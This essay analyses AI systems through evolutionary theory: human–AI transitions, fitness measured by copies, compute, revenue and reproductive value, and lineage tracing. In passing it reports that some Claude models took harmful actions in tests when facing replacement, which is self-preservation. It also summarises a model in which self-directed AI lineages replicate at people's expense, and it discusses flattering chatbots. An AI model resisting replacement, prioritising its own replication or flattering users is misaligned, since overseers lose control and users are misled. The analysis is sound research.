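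It is hard to explain how such a transition starts, because groups cannot undergo selection until they reproduce, yet group reproduction is complicated enough that we would expect selection among groups to have produced it. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposes that the environment can supply the means of reproduction that groups lack, much as a host cell supplies a virus with copying machinery. He imagines microbes that form mats around the reeds in a pond. When one mat sinks, cells from another drift over and start a new mat on the empty reed. Mats now have offspring that resemble them, even though the cells have no special ability to reproduce as a group, and longer-lasting mats leave more offspring.

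Rainey also reports an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The experimenters put equal numbers of each into 60 wells, which therefore looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 wells and started 60 new ones from the other 30, using two samples of about 100 cells from each. When they chose the surviving wells at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the wells closest to yellow, both strains survived, because selection between wells outweighed selection within them.

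This worked because the experimenters kept choosing. The transition would be complete if the bacteria evolved a way to keep the mixture stable themselves, for instance by sticking together. Mathematical models suggest that such interactions can evolve, and that offspring groups can then keep resembling their parents without outside help.

A company could run a similar experiment with teams of AI agents. If it copied whole teams according to their results, an agent that only caught its teammates' mistakes could spread. If it instead copied the agents with the best individual records, that agent would probably disappear.

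### Could people and AI form a new unit?

Rainey argues that a person and an AI device could become a single unit of selection without anyone inserting anything into human genes. The device would have to affect how many children its owner has, for example by influencing the owner's health or choice of partner. Children would also have to receive a device carrying what their parents' devices had learned. Rainey imagines a law that makes both ownership and copying compulsory. Selection could then act on the pair, and he expects the person and device would come to depend on each other so much that the law was no longer needed. He suspects that inheritance from one parent would work best, as it does for mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy.

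Rainey argues that an AI system and its owner could adapt to each other quickly, because the system can learn from its owner and change the owner's behavior, whereas a hammer barely responds to its owner. Rainey is replying to the objection that people have always made tools and passed them on, yet nobody thinks a carpenter and a hammer are becoming one organism.

Inheritance seems a more serious difficulty. If most families use models from the same few companies, their devices will differ mainly in what they have learned from the family, and updates may erase much of that. If updates replaced a fifth of this material each year, only about 0.4 percent would be left after 25 years, roughly a human generation. Human generations are also much longer than the life of an AI product.

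Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg developed the idea in a 2025 paper in *PNAS*. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they suggest that people might provide energy and reproduction while AI served as the information center. They see early signs in AI's influence on whom people meet, in the way people and AI shape each other, and in people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions, though these signs show dependence rather than inheritance. The institute calls the idea still speculative and says the outcome will depend more on how societies govern AI than on the technology. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, which introduces the journal issue containing Rainey's earlier paper, also calls this line of work more speculative than the others in the issue.

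Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes three evolutionary relationships between people and AI systems. In the first, AI systems persist and change the conditions under which people evolve, but do not reproduce. Rainey places today's language models in this category. In the second, AI systems evolve as independent lineages and form partnerships with people, as separate species sometimes do. In the third, families pass down AI systems. Only the second and third could produce a new evolutionary individual, because only they allow the combination of person and AI to reproduce as a unit. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that such a combination would still need further organization to be a single mind.

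Rainey's most practical suggestion is that AI could help businesses, which compete but seldom reproduce, to make copies of themselves. If a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were stored in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place and hire new people around it. The new business would resemble the old one, and competition could favor the combinations of staff and software that were best at producing more businesses like themselves. Rainey expects that such businesses would tend to hire and keep people who followed the system's routines.

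This version avoids some of the problems with the family device, because a business can copy software exactly and open a new branch within months. But businesses that bought the same product would also resemble one another, so resemblance between parent and offspring would not be enough to show heredity.

If a transition did occur, the people involved could lose much of their independence. The complex cell began as a partnership between two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, because creating AI would not guarantee them control. Hochberg is less worried, and points out that earlier transitions led to more complex and stable forms of life, even though the parts lost their autonomy. However, that stability belonged to the new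 whole, so it offers little reassurance about what happens to the parts.

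## Counting copies, compute and market share

In the example of companies X and Y, we knew the copying rates because we made them up. For real AI systems, we see only how many copies, customers or dollars each one ended up with, which is partly due to luck. A model can also be common by one of these counts and very rare by another.

### Fitness as an expectation

Suppose two developers publish fine-tuned models that differ only in name. A popular newsletter mentions one of them, and a month later it has ten times as many users as the other. If fitness were the number of users a model ends up with, this model would be ten times as fit as the other. "The fittest models spread" would also be true by definition, because "fittest" would just mean "most widely spread". Biologists usually avoid this problem by treating fitness as an expected number, meaning the average that would result if the same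 individual faced the same circumstances many times. By that measure, the two models are equally fit, and the difference in users is due to luck.

Actual counts are our main evidence about expected ones, but a single count is poor evidence. Suppose two identical models are each expected to have two fine-tuned descendants in a year, and other developers choose their starting models independently. The chance that the two leave different numbers of descendants is about 79 percent, so ranking them by descendants would usually put one above the other even though they are identical. Averages over many models are more reliable. If 100 models with some trait averaged three descendants and 100 without it averaged two, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because the standard error of the difference would be only about 0.2. Real counts are usually much more uneven, with a few models attracting most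 of the interest, so real comparisons need larger samples.

### Files, downloads and instances

The number of copies seems the most natural measure of fitness for a weight file, but it can mean the number of stored files, downloads or running instances. Stored files are cheap to keep, since a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary disk. They are also almost impossible to count, because nobody publishes a list of backups.

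Downloads are easier to count, because Hugging Face displays a recent total for each model. They suit models with open weights, since each download makes a copy. But the total can differ from the number of copies in use, because a company may download a file once and run it on a thousand machines, or an automated test may download the same file every night and then delete it. Researchers also cannot use downloads to compare open models with Claude or GPT-6, whose weights are not available to download.

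Running instances are closer to what people use. They suit prompts as well as weights, because we can count the instances that run a given prompt even if the underlying model changes. However, it is hard to decide what period to count over. Lopez's estimate of 15.8 billion GPT-4o instances includes every conversation over about four months, or roughly 124 million a day. If each conversation kept a copy of the model busy for one minute in total, an average of about 86,000 instances would have been active at once.

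The number of instances also depends on how people divide the work. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for its search on the Navier–Stokes problem. If it had used 1,000 agents for ten times as long, the model would have had a tenth as many instances but done about the same amount of work.

### Why archived weights persist without spreading

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic will still withdraw old models from service, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. According to its developer page *Model deprecations*, retiring old models ensures capacity for new releases.

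An archived weight file persists but does not multiply. If the number of weight files doubled every year, the archived file's share of the total would halve every year, falling to about a thousandth of its original value after ten years. The file also doesn't grow, unlike the aspens that philosophers can cite if they accept persistence without reproduction as a kind of fitness.

A retired Anthropic model's expected number of running instances may still be above zero, since Anthropic hopes to make past models available again. If a model had a 2 percent chance of returning next year with a million instances, the expected number would be 20,000, although the most likely number would be zero.

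Anthropic gives several reasons for its promise, including users' attachment to particular models, the needs of researchers, and the harmful actions some Claude models took in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Although resistance is among these reasons, preservation on these terms does not select for it, because the promise covers compliant models as well as resistant ones and the covariance between resistance and preservation is therefore zero.

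Anthropic was more selective about which retired models to keep running. As it explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it retired that model on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved its playful and philosophical character, and has not promised to do the same for every model. As with GPT-4o, the model's character seems to have helped keep it in use, but two cases are too few to establish a trend.

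### When copies share one fate

Even if we know the expected number of copies exactly, it can be a bad guide to what will happen over several generations. Suppose a lineage triples in a good period and shrinks to a fifth of its size in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The average growth factor is

(3 + 0.2)/2 = 1.6

If each copy has good or bad luck independently of the others, a large lineage will grow by about 60 percent per period. But if all the copies share the same luck, the lineage as a whole either triples or shrinks to a fifth. One good period and one bad one turn 100 copies into 60, in either order. The typical growth factor per period is the geometric mean,

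√(3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.77

so over time the lineage will almost certainly shrink.

The average is correct but depends on rare successes. After ten periods, the expected size of the lineage is about 110 times its starting size, and more than half of that comes from the one case in 1,024 in which all ten periods are good. Yet the lineage has a 62 percent chance of ending up smaller than it started.

A lineage can reduce this risk by spreading its copies across different conditions. Suppose half the copies run with one provider and half with another, the two providers' outcomes are independent, and the owner redistributes the copies equally after every period. The lineage then triples a quarter of the time, grows by a factor of 1.6 half the time, and shrinks to a fifth a quarter of the time. Its typical growth factor rises to about 1.11, although the average is still 1.6.

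Instances of one model often succeed or fail together, since a flaw in the weights affects all of them and a company can withdraw them all on the same day. The geometric mean of growth is therefore more relevant to a model family than to a family of deer living in different forests. Over many generations, it is usually appropriate to compare lineages by their expected logarithm of growth, because averaging the logarithm gives the geometric mean.

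### A model of human–AI coexistence

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use this effect to ask when natural selection would favor AI systems that help people. They treat each instance as an individual. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several individuals. Instances that share a heritable policy, such as those from one model family or training recipe, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they take to last between three months and a year.

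In each generation, an instance either provides a service to people or spends all its resources on replication. A self-directed instance leaves m offspring in a normal generation, and a helpful one leaves m(1 − c), where c is the cost of helping. With probability p, a shock such as a hardware failure hits the whole lineage. In the simplest case, people then restore every helpful instance and no self-directed ones, and each restored instance leaves h offspring. If a share f of the instances help, the lineage's expected logarithm of growth is

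I(f) = p log(fh) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − fc))

This is highest at f = p/c, or at f = 1 if p is larger than c. For example, let p = 0.05, c = 0.10, m = 2 and h = 1.

| Share of instances that help | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a shock | Average growth | Typical growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 | 1.90 | 0 |
| Half | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.83 | 1.78 |
| All | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.76 | 1.75 |

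The lineage that never helps is the fittest by average growth, but the first shock will destroy it. The lineage in which half the instances help does best in the long run. Helping slows growth a little in normal times but benefits the lineage after a disaster.

This result depends on people's ability to tell which instances have helped. Suppose they restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. With the values above, selection favors some helping only if s is more than about 0.74. Selection also does not favor helping when the benefits reach every lineage equally. If a lineage made people richer, and so better able to maintain all AI systems, its rivals would benefit just as much without doing the work.

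The incentive also weakens if lineages can recover on their own. In the same example, it disappears once a lineage can restore itself about 53 percent as well as people can, even if people never make mistakes. A growing AI population can also weaken the incentive by spreading a fixed amount of human help over more instances.

Lo and Zhao then ask whether selection favors enough helping for people to survive. It may not, because selection maximizes the growth of AI lineages rather than that of people. If AI systems depend entirely on people to recover from shocks, the human population cannot die out in their model, since its decline would leave AI more exposed to shocks. If AI can recover and grow without people, the outcome can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran one version with 1,000 random sequences of shocks, all from the same starting point. In 52 percent of them, AI became helpful enough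 within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing.

These results depend on what counts as an individual. Mixing helpful and self-directed behavior protects a lineage only if its instances choose independently. Lo and Zhao also consider lineages whose instances all act together. In the table's example, a lineage whose instances all helped half the time and were all self-directed the other half would die out the first time a shock occurred while they were self-directed, so the best lineage would always help. Instances with the same weights and similar prompts often behave alike, so it is questionable to assume they choose independently.

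Selection in the model can also be very slow. In three cases that Lo and Zhao simulated, the population typically needed 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come close to the best mixture, or 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, which seems right, since AI companies have so far changed their methods every few months.

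### Compute as a counterpart to energy

In Lo and Zhao's model, each instance is a fixed amount of computing power, so population size measures compute. If engineers made an AI system run on half as many chips, its population would halve even if it kept all its customers.

The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed a comparable measure for living things in the 1970s. An oak and a mouse are hard to compare by counting offspring, but both need energy. Van Valen suggested measuring fitness by the energy that organisms control, especially what remains for growth and reproduction after they have used what they need to stay alive. He called this remainder expansive energy. He also thought the total supply was roughly fixed, so one species could gain energy only if others lost it.

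In *Energy as a Common Currency for Understanding Embodied Evolution*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related suggestion about robots. They point out that researchers usually judge evolved robots by tasks, such as how far they travel. Two robot arms might reach the same number of targets although the heavier one drains its energy reserve much faster. Xie and colleagues would therefore also record how much energy each robot takes in and uses, and how long it can keep going. A robot does well by this standard if it maintains a reserve, and heavy consumption counts against it.

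The analogy with compute is good in some ways. Chips run on electricity, and the supply of both is limited in the short run, so a company that gives more chips to one model has fewer for the rest. Compute share can also be used to compare models of different sizes, or a chatbot with a video generator. It suits running instances and companies best, but it works poorly for prompts, which can succeed by using less compute, as those in the token condition of the simulated market did.

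The analogy's main weakness is that an animal gains energy by eating, whereas a model uses compute when it runs. For a company, compute is mainly an expense. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center".

For example, suppose two models have equally many customers, and each earns enough to pay for four units of compute a day. The first needs three units to serve its customers and the second needs one. The first model then accounts for 75 percent of the compute used to serve customers. But it has only one unit left for growth, while the second has three, so its share of the surplus is 25 percent. Van Valen's expansive energy corresponds to the surplus, so by that measure the first model is a third as fit as the second. Measuring fitness by the compute used to serve customers would make it look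 three times as fit.

Companies publish little about how much compute they use, so most of the available figures are in dollars. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing in the first six months of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year before. Its computing costs rose again in the third quarter, while its revenue per dollar of compute fell to $1.70, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Judging Anthropic's success by its spending on compute would therefore have overstated its growth in that quarter.

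Promises to buy compute are an even less reliable guide. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure. OpenAI has committed around $750 billion, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a December 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. These figures give Anthropic 54 percent of the two companies' total, but they cover different periods. OpenAI's commitments run to the end of the decade, whereas Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that only a little over half of Anthropic's, or more than $450 billion, fall due by 2030. If only commitments up to about 2030 are counted, Anthropic's share falls to roughly 38 percent.

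These commitments equal about fifteen times current annualized revenue for OpenAI and about eleven times for Anthropic. They reflect what managers and lenders expect to happen, so a lineage could control a great deal of compute for years because investors had overestimated it.

### Market share and the replicator equation

Market share fits products and companies, which customers accept or reject as wholes. A standard equation from evolutionary game theory, the replicator equation, describes how shares change when competitors grow at different rates:

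dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is the share of competitor i, f_i is its growth rate, and f̄ is the average growth rate, weighted by share. A competitor gains share only if it grows faster than this average. A company can therefore double its sales and still lose share if the rest of the market triples.

With two competitors, the ratio of their shares changes exponentially:

x₁(t)/x₂(t) = [x₁(0)/x₂(0)] × e^((f₁ − f₂)t)

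This version assumes constant growth rates, but only the difference between them matters.

We can try the equation on OpenAI and Anthropic. The usual figure for comparing them is annualized revenue, or run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. OpenAI's run rate rose from $20 billion at the start of 2026 to almost $50 billion in September, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), a Reuters report based on an unnamed source. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Patience (2026) in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. It was $81 billion on October 31, up $10 billion from September 30, according to Khaleej Times, which cites Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing.

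OpenAI's second-quarter revenue comes from Business Standard, and Anthropic's comes from Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). The third-quarter revenue figures come from The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* and Khaleej Times.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
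| Run rate, start of 2026 | $20 billion | $9 billion | 31% |
| Revenue, second quarter | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | 63% |
| Revenue, third quarter | $10 billion | $17.0 billion | 63% |
| Run rate, end of September | $50 billion | $71 billion | 59% |
| Run rate, end of October | $50 billion (assumed) | $81 billion | 62% |

Between January and September, OpenAI's run rate grew by a factor of 2.5 and Anthropic's by a factor of 7.9, so OpenAI lost share despite its growth. The difference between their continuous growth rates averaged about 0.128 per month. If this difference had been constant, their run rates would have been equal in early July. But Anthropic's revenue was already well above OpenAI's in the second quarter, so Anthropic's growth relative to OpenAI must have been faster in the spring and slower in the summer.

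OpenAI's run rate was again about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times. If it was also $50 billion at the end of October, Anthropic's share was then 62 percent. Extending the January-to-September calculation by one month gives the same result. Both companies had slowed by about the same amount, so the difference between their growth rates had hardly changed. If the difference stayed at 0.128, Anthropic would have 91 percent of the two companies' combined revenue by the end of 2027. The equation doesn't make that likely, because rivals can cut prices or release better products.

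The shares also depend on the period the revenue covers. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic over all of 2025, but by year's end its run rate was only about 2.2 times as high. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than Anthropic's, so Anthropic gained no share relative to OpenAI when measured by quarterly revenue.

### How accounting changes the shares

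OpenAI and Anthropic also count their revenue differently. In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $70 billion. On October 8, Mills (2026) put it at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

Accounts of the discrepancy differ. Reuters's source said it came mainly from an attempt to make OpenAI's figures comparable with Anthropic's. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, a source told CNBC that the $68 billion figure CNBC had reported earlier included gross revenue from partnerships. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* says investors heard that revenue had grown by 70 percent and applied this to an earlier figure of $40 billion, which gives $68 billion.

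One real difference between the companies is that Anthropic counts sales through cloud providers such as Amazon, while OpenAI does not. Business Standard reports that these sales made up half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that Anthropic pays the providers about 16 percent of them. If the proportions were still the same in September 2026, there are several ways to calculate Anthropic's share:

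| Method of counting | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each company reports it | $50 billion | $71 billion | 59% |
| Deducting Anthropic's payments to cloud providers | $50 billion | $65 billion | 57% |
| Using the earlier figure for OpenAI | $70 billion | $71 billion | 50% |
| Leaving out Anthropic's cloud sales | $50 billion | $35.5 billion | 42% |

Either company could therefore be larger, depending on the accounting. The rise in Anthropic's share is more certain than its size. Even if the share was only 42 percent in September, the same method would have put it at about 18 percent in January. Both figures leave out every other developer, so they are not shares of the whole market.

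Market share is a poor measure of a weight file's fitness, because a product can keep its customers when the company changes the model behind it. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled after GPT-6.2 disappointed users. This suggests that a new model affects how fast its company grows. But most of OpenAI's revenue in November must have come from customers it had won with earlier models, so total revenue is weak evidence about GPT-6.2 itself. A company can also gain market share by selling below cost, but only while investors are willing to cover the losses.

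### Revenue, tokens and users

We could also measure a product's market share by its users or by the tokens it processes. Suppose a market has only two products, P and Q. P has 90 users who each pay $20 and use a million tokens a month. Q has ten business users who each use 50 million tokens a month and pay $5 per million. P has 90 percent of the users, 15 percent of the tokens and 42 percent of the revenue.

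Public figures show similar differences. In October 2025, OpenAI said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week and that it processed over six billion tokens a minute for outside developers. Later that month, Google said that its Gemini app had 650 million monthly users and that it processed seven billion tokens a minute for developers. A product has at least as many monthly users as weekly users, so ChatGPT was ahead in users, while Google had 54 percent of the two companies' developer tokens. The token counts leave out use of the companies' own apps, so the 54 percent is not a share of all use.

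Token counts are also flawed measures. A model that writes long answers or reasons at length before answering will process more tokens than a concise one, even if customers find the two equally useful. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and a token from a small, cheap model counts as much as one from an expensive model.

Anthropic's recent growth has come mainly from customers who pay by use. A News reports that its usage-based revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $24.2 billion higher than a year earlier, while its subscription revenue was $6.5 billion higher. Usage made up about 79 percent of the combined increase. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, though they would add almost nothing to a count of users.

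The way customers pay can affect which traits spread. If they pay a fixed subscription, a chatbot that keeps them talking only adds to its company's costs unless it also persuades them to renew. If they pay by the token, longer conversations bring in more money. Advertising can do the same even when users pay nothing, because people who stay longer may see more ads. According to Hindustan Times, ChatGPT's advertising business has reached $3 billion in annualized revenue, and OpenAI plans to expand it. With advertising, an engagement-seeking persona that once gained only users could also gain revenue, without any change in the persona or its users.

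## Influence on later models, and how the four measures compare

Copies, compute and market share all describe what a model has now. Suppose a laboratory trains a model that no customer ever uses, has it write training data for three later products, and then stops running it. The model scores close to zero on all three measures, although much of what the products can do came from it. Biologists measure this kind of success with reproductive value.

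### Fisher's reproductive value

The geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher introduced reproductive value in 1930. According to *A model of the effect of uncertainty* (2014), he wanted to know how much people of a given age contribute, on average, to the ancestry of future generations. A census counts a newborn and a 25-year-old equally, but one may expect far more descendants than the other. The difference is larger in insects. If only one butterfly egg in a hundred survives to breed, an adult about to breed is worth about a hundred eggs.

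Counting offspring does not solve the problem, because offspring also differ in their prospects. Grafen (2006), in *A theory of Fisher’s reproductive value*, shows that a parent's reproductive value is the sum of its shares in the reproductive values of its offspring. In a species with two parents, each parent's share is a half. Crewe, Gratwick and Grafen (2017), in *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, also count the parent's own survival. In their example, a ten-year-old individual has a 90 percent chance of living another year and has three offspring, so its value is

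W = 0.9v₁₁ + (3/2)v₀

where v₁₁ is the reproductive value of an eleven-year-old and v₀ that of a newborn.

Early success can be a poor guide to later ancestry. *Individuals’ expected genetic contributions to future generations* (Reid, Nietlisbach and colleagues, 2019) used more than 20 years of family records for the song sparrows on a small Canadian island. Of the birds that survived to adulthood, 67 percent of females and 71 percent of males had made no genetic contribution to the population 20 years after they hatched, though many of them had raised chicks. A bird's lifespan and number of offspring typically explained less than half of the variation in its long-term genetic contribution.

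### An ancestry graph for models

We can apply Grafen's rule to AI by drawing a graph with an arrow from each source to every model that inherits from it. The number on an arrow, s_ij, is the share of successor j's inherited content that came from source i. A source can be a model or a body of human writing, and the shares for each successor add up to 1. The reproductive value of source i is then

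v_i = Σ_j s_ij v_j

where the sum covers its direct successors. To start the calculation, we give each model in the final generation a value equal to its share of that generation.

Suppose the present models are A and B, and two generations follow:

| Successor | Generation | Sources of its inherited content |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50% A, 50% human text |
| D | 1 | 50% A, 50% human text |
| E | 1 | 60% B, 40% human text |
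| F | 2 | 20% C, 50% E, 30% human text |
| G | 2 | 50% E, 20% B, 30% human text |

After one generation, A is ahead. It has two successors to B's one, and it supplies 33 percent of the average successor's content, compared with 20 percent for B.

For the next generation, we multiply the shares along each path and add the results. B contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to G through E and 0.20 directly, for a total of 0.50. It contributes 0.30 to F, all through E. If F and G count equally, B's reproductive value is the average, 0.40. A contributes only to F, through C, with a share of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so its value is 0.05. Human text supplies the remaining 0.55. B contributes eight times as much as A because D left no successors and C contributed little to the next generation.

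Demographers use the same arithmetic. *Sensitivity analysis on the declining population in Japan* calculates how much a woman born in one prefecture contributes to granddaughters born in another by multiplying the contributions at each step, then adding the products for every place her daughters might have been born. We can also work backward from descendants to ancestors. *A demographic model for sex ratio evolution* mentions that reproductive value can be defined as the probability that a randomly chosen future gene traces back to a given individual. Likewise, a randomly chosen piece of inherited content from F or G has a 40 percent chance of tracing back to B.

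Multiplying the shares assumes that E passes on what it got from B in the same proportion as everything else. Genes come close to this, because each of a parent's two copies of a gene has an even chance of reaching a given child. Developers who distill a model can choose which skills to copy. If F's developers copied only E's programming skills, and E had learned all of those from B, then B's share of F would be 0.50 instead of 0.30. If E had learned them all from human text, B's share would be zero.

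The result also depends on how we weight the final generation. If F ran on nine times as much compute as G and we weighted them by compute, B's value would fall to 0.32 and A's would rise to 0.09. Reproductive value therefore doesn't replace the other measures, since we need one of them to weight the successors.

Later models may also fail to inherit a particular trait. *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) uses a version of reproductive value that allows for mutation, in which each step of descent is faithful with probability 1 − u. If one of B's habits survives each step with probability 0.8, B's reproductive value for that habit is about 0.27 rather than 0.40.

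A model's influence on later models depends on access to its answers as well as on its quality. Maciejewski (2013), in *Reproductive Value in Graph-structured Populations*, shows that equally fertile individuals in a network can differ in their expected number of offspring because some have more connections. Similarly, two equally good models could differ in influence if ten laboratories can train on one model's answers but only the owner can train on the other's.

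### Estimating the links

The simplest evidence of descent is documented parentage, such as the links that uploaders record on Hugging Face. These links usually identify a parent but not how much it contributed, and they omit anything the uploader doesn't mention. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) note in *PhyloLM* that people were adding a few hundred language models to the site every day, only a small minority with details of their training.

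Investigators who have both models' weights can test whether the models share an origin. Two networks that began from different random numbers should have almost uncorrelated weights. Across a million independent pairs of weights, chance would rarely produce a correlation above 0.003, whereas a lightly fine-tuned model has nearly the same weights as its parent. Someone could hide the relationship by reordering a network's internal units, so the test has to match up the units before comparing weights. It would still miss distillation, which transmits no weights. Investigators also can't tell from a correlation which model came first.

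Yax and colleagues' method, PhyloLM, needs only a model's outputs. It borrows a measure of genetic distance and treats each model as a population, each opening snippet of text as a gene, and each continuation as a variant of that gene. The snippets come from mathematical writing or from code. Yax and colleagues settled on 128 snippets and 32 continuations of each, or 4,096 short queries per model. They compare only the first four characters of each continuation when the models divide text into tokens differently. If P₁ and P₂ are the frequencies with which two models give a certain continuation of a certain snippet, the models' similarity is

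S = ΣP₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)

with the sums taken over all snippets and continuations, and their distance is −log S. For example, suppose there is one snippet, which one model continues with "the" 80 percent of the time and "a" 20 percent of the time, while the other uses each word half the time. Their similarity is about 0.86 and their distance about 0.15. Software then builds a family tree from the distances between all pairs of models.

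Yax and colleagues tested the method on five models from the Mistral family whose developers had published their ancestry. The tree built from mathematical snippets matched the true one exactly, while the tree built from code had the right branches but put the root in the wrong place. Five models can form 15 different branching patterns, or 105 counting the position of the root, so these results are unlikely to be luck, although the test was small.

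The results were less clear for the full set of 111 open and 45 closed models. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models mostly grouped with their relatives, but Falcon, OPT, Pythia and GPT-3 models were mixed together. Yax and colleagues point out that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models had all trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Similar outputs can therefore result from similar training data rather than descent, as we would expect from Dalla Riva's proof about models trained on the same text.

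The method also relies on biologists' tree-building software, which assumes that common ancestors are extinct and so places every model at the tip of a branch, even Mistral 7B, the parent of other models in the tree. Many closed models are available only through chat interfaces that add text to the prompt, and Yax and colleagues could use only 14 of the 45 closed models in the same way as the open ones. A tree also can't show a model with several parents, and the distance between two models doesn't measure the share that one inherited from the other. The distances did predict about 48 percent of the variation in benchmark scores between models, which suggests that they reflect ability but doesn't show that they reflect descent.

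To trace a behavior to training data, the most direct method is to train a model with a source and again without it. Dong and colleagues did something close to this when they compared students of the same teacher with and without a trait. The method is reliable but expensive, since every source requires another training run. Researchers can instead estimate the effect of removing one example, z, from a training set of n examples. The change in the model's error on a test question, t, is roughly

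(1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the error and H is a matrix that describes how the gradient changes with the weights. For a model with seven billion weights, H has 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to simplify it. The formula is also an approximation meant for small changes, and leaving out a rival's entire output is a large change.

Even perfect experiments would not always give shares that add up to 1. Suppose two sources each contain enough examples to teach a model to flatter. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so each seems to have no influence, but removing both would eliminate the habit. We could divide the credit by averaging each source's effect over every possible order of adding the sources, which gives each of these two a half. But that requires a result for every combination of sources, and twenty sources have more than a million combinations.

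### Weights, data and designs have no common scale

Biologists face a milder version of the problem of combining different kinds of inheritance. A father passes his Y chromosome to his sons and his X chromosome to his daughters, while mitochondrial genes normally come from the mother. These sets of genes all consist of DNA, but Crewe and colleagues point out that the number of offspring we credit to a parent still depends on which set we are studying, so they restrict each analysis to one set.

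Suppose a developer starts with company A's open weights, fine-tunes them on answers from company B's model, and copies the design of its agent from a paper by company C. There are several ways to divide the credit:

| Method | A's weights | B's data | C's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size: 140 gigabytes, 1 gigabyte and a few pages | 99% | 1% | almost none |
| Cost of a substitute: $10 million, $2 million and $8 million | 50% | 10% | 40% |
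| Whether the agent would exist in its present form without it | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Size is easy to measure but has little to do with importance. The cost of a substitute is a more sensible measure, but A's share would rise if data became cheaper, even with no change in the agent. Dalla Riva avoids this problem by asking only how likely developers are to keep or reuse a lineage. That is enough to tell whether a lineage leaves successors, but not how much of each successor comes from it.

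It seems best to draw a separate graph for each trait. For a tendency to flatter, we can ask how much the agent's rate of flattery would change if the developer had used different weights, data or design. These effects are all in the same unit. The drawback is that a model then has a separate reproductive value for each trait.

No ancestry graph includes every kind of influence. Dalla Riva notes that the code models write becomes infrastructure and that the text they write changes the informational environment. A model that wrote the software used to train its successor could greatly affect that successor without contributing to its weights, data or design.

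### One ecosystem scored four ways

Suppose an ecosystem has only four models and we have somehow agreed on a scale for influence. A model's successor influence is then its share of what the next generation inherits from the four, excluding human text.

| Model | Copies | Compute | Revenue | Successor influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | 98% | 15% | 5% | 30% |
| Paid model | 1.5% | 30% | 80% | 20% |
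| Free chatbot | 0.5% | 50% | 15% | none |
| Unreleased teacher | almost none | 5% | none | 50% |

A different model comes first in each column. The open model has nearly all the copies because anyone can download it, the free chatbot uses the most compute because it has the most users, and the paid model earns the most. The teacher runs on a few machines inside one company, but it has the most influence on later models because it writes training data for the next generation.

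The choice of measure also changes which traits seem to be spreading. Suppose the four models had equal shares on every measure a year ago, and that only the paid model and the free chatbot flatter their users. The flattering models then started with 50 percent on each measure and now have 2 percent of copies, 80 percent of compute, 95 percent of revenue and 20 percent of successor influence. Someone could claim that selection favors flattery by citing compute or revenue, or that it works against flattery by citing copies or successor influence.

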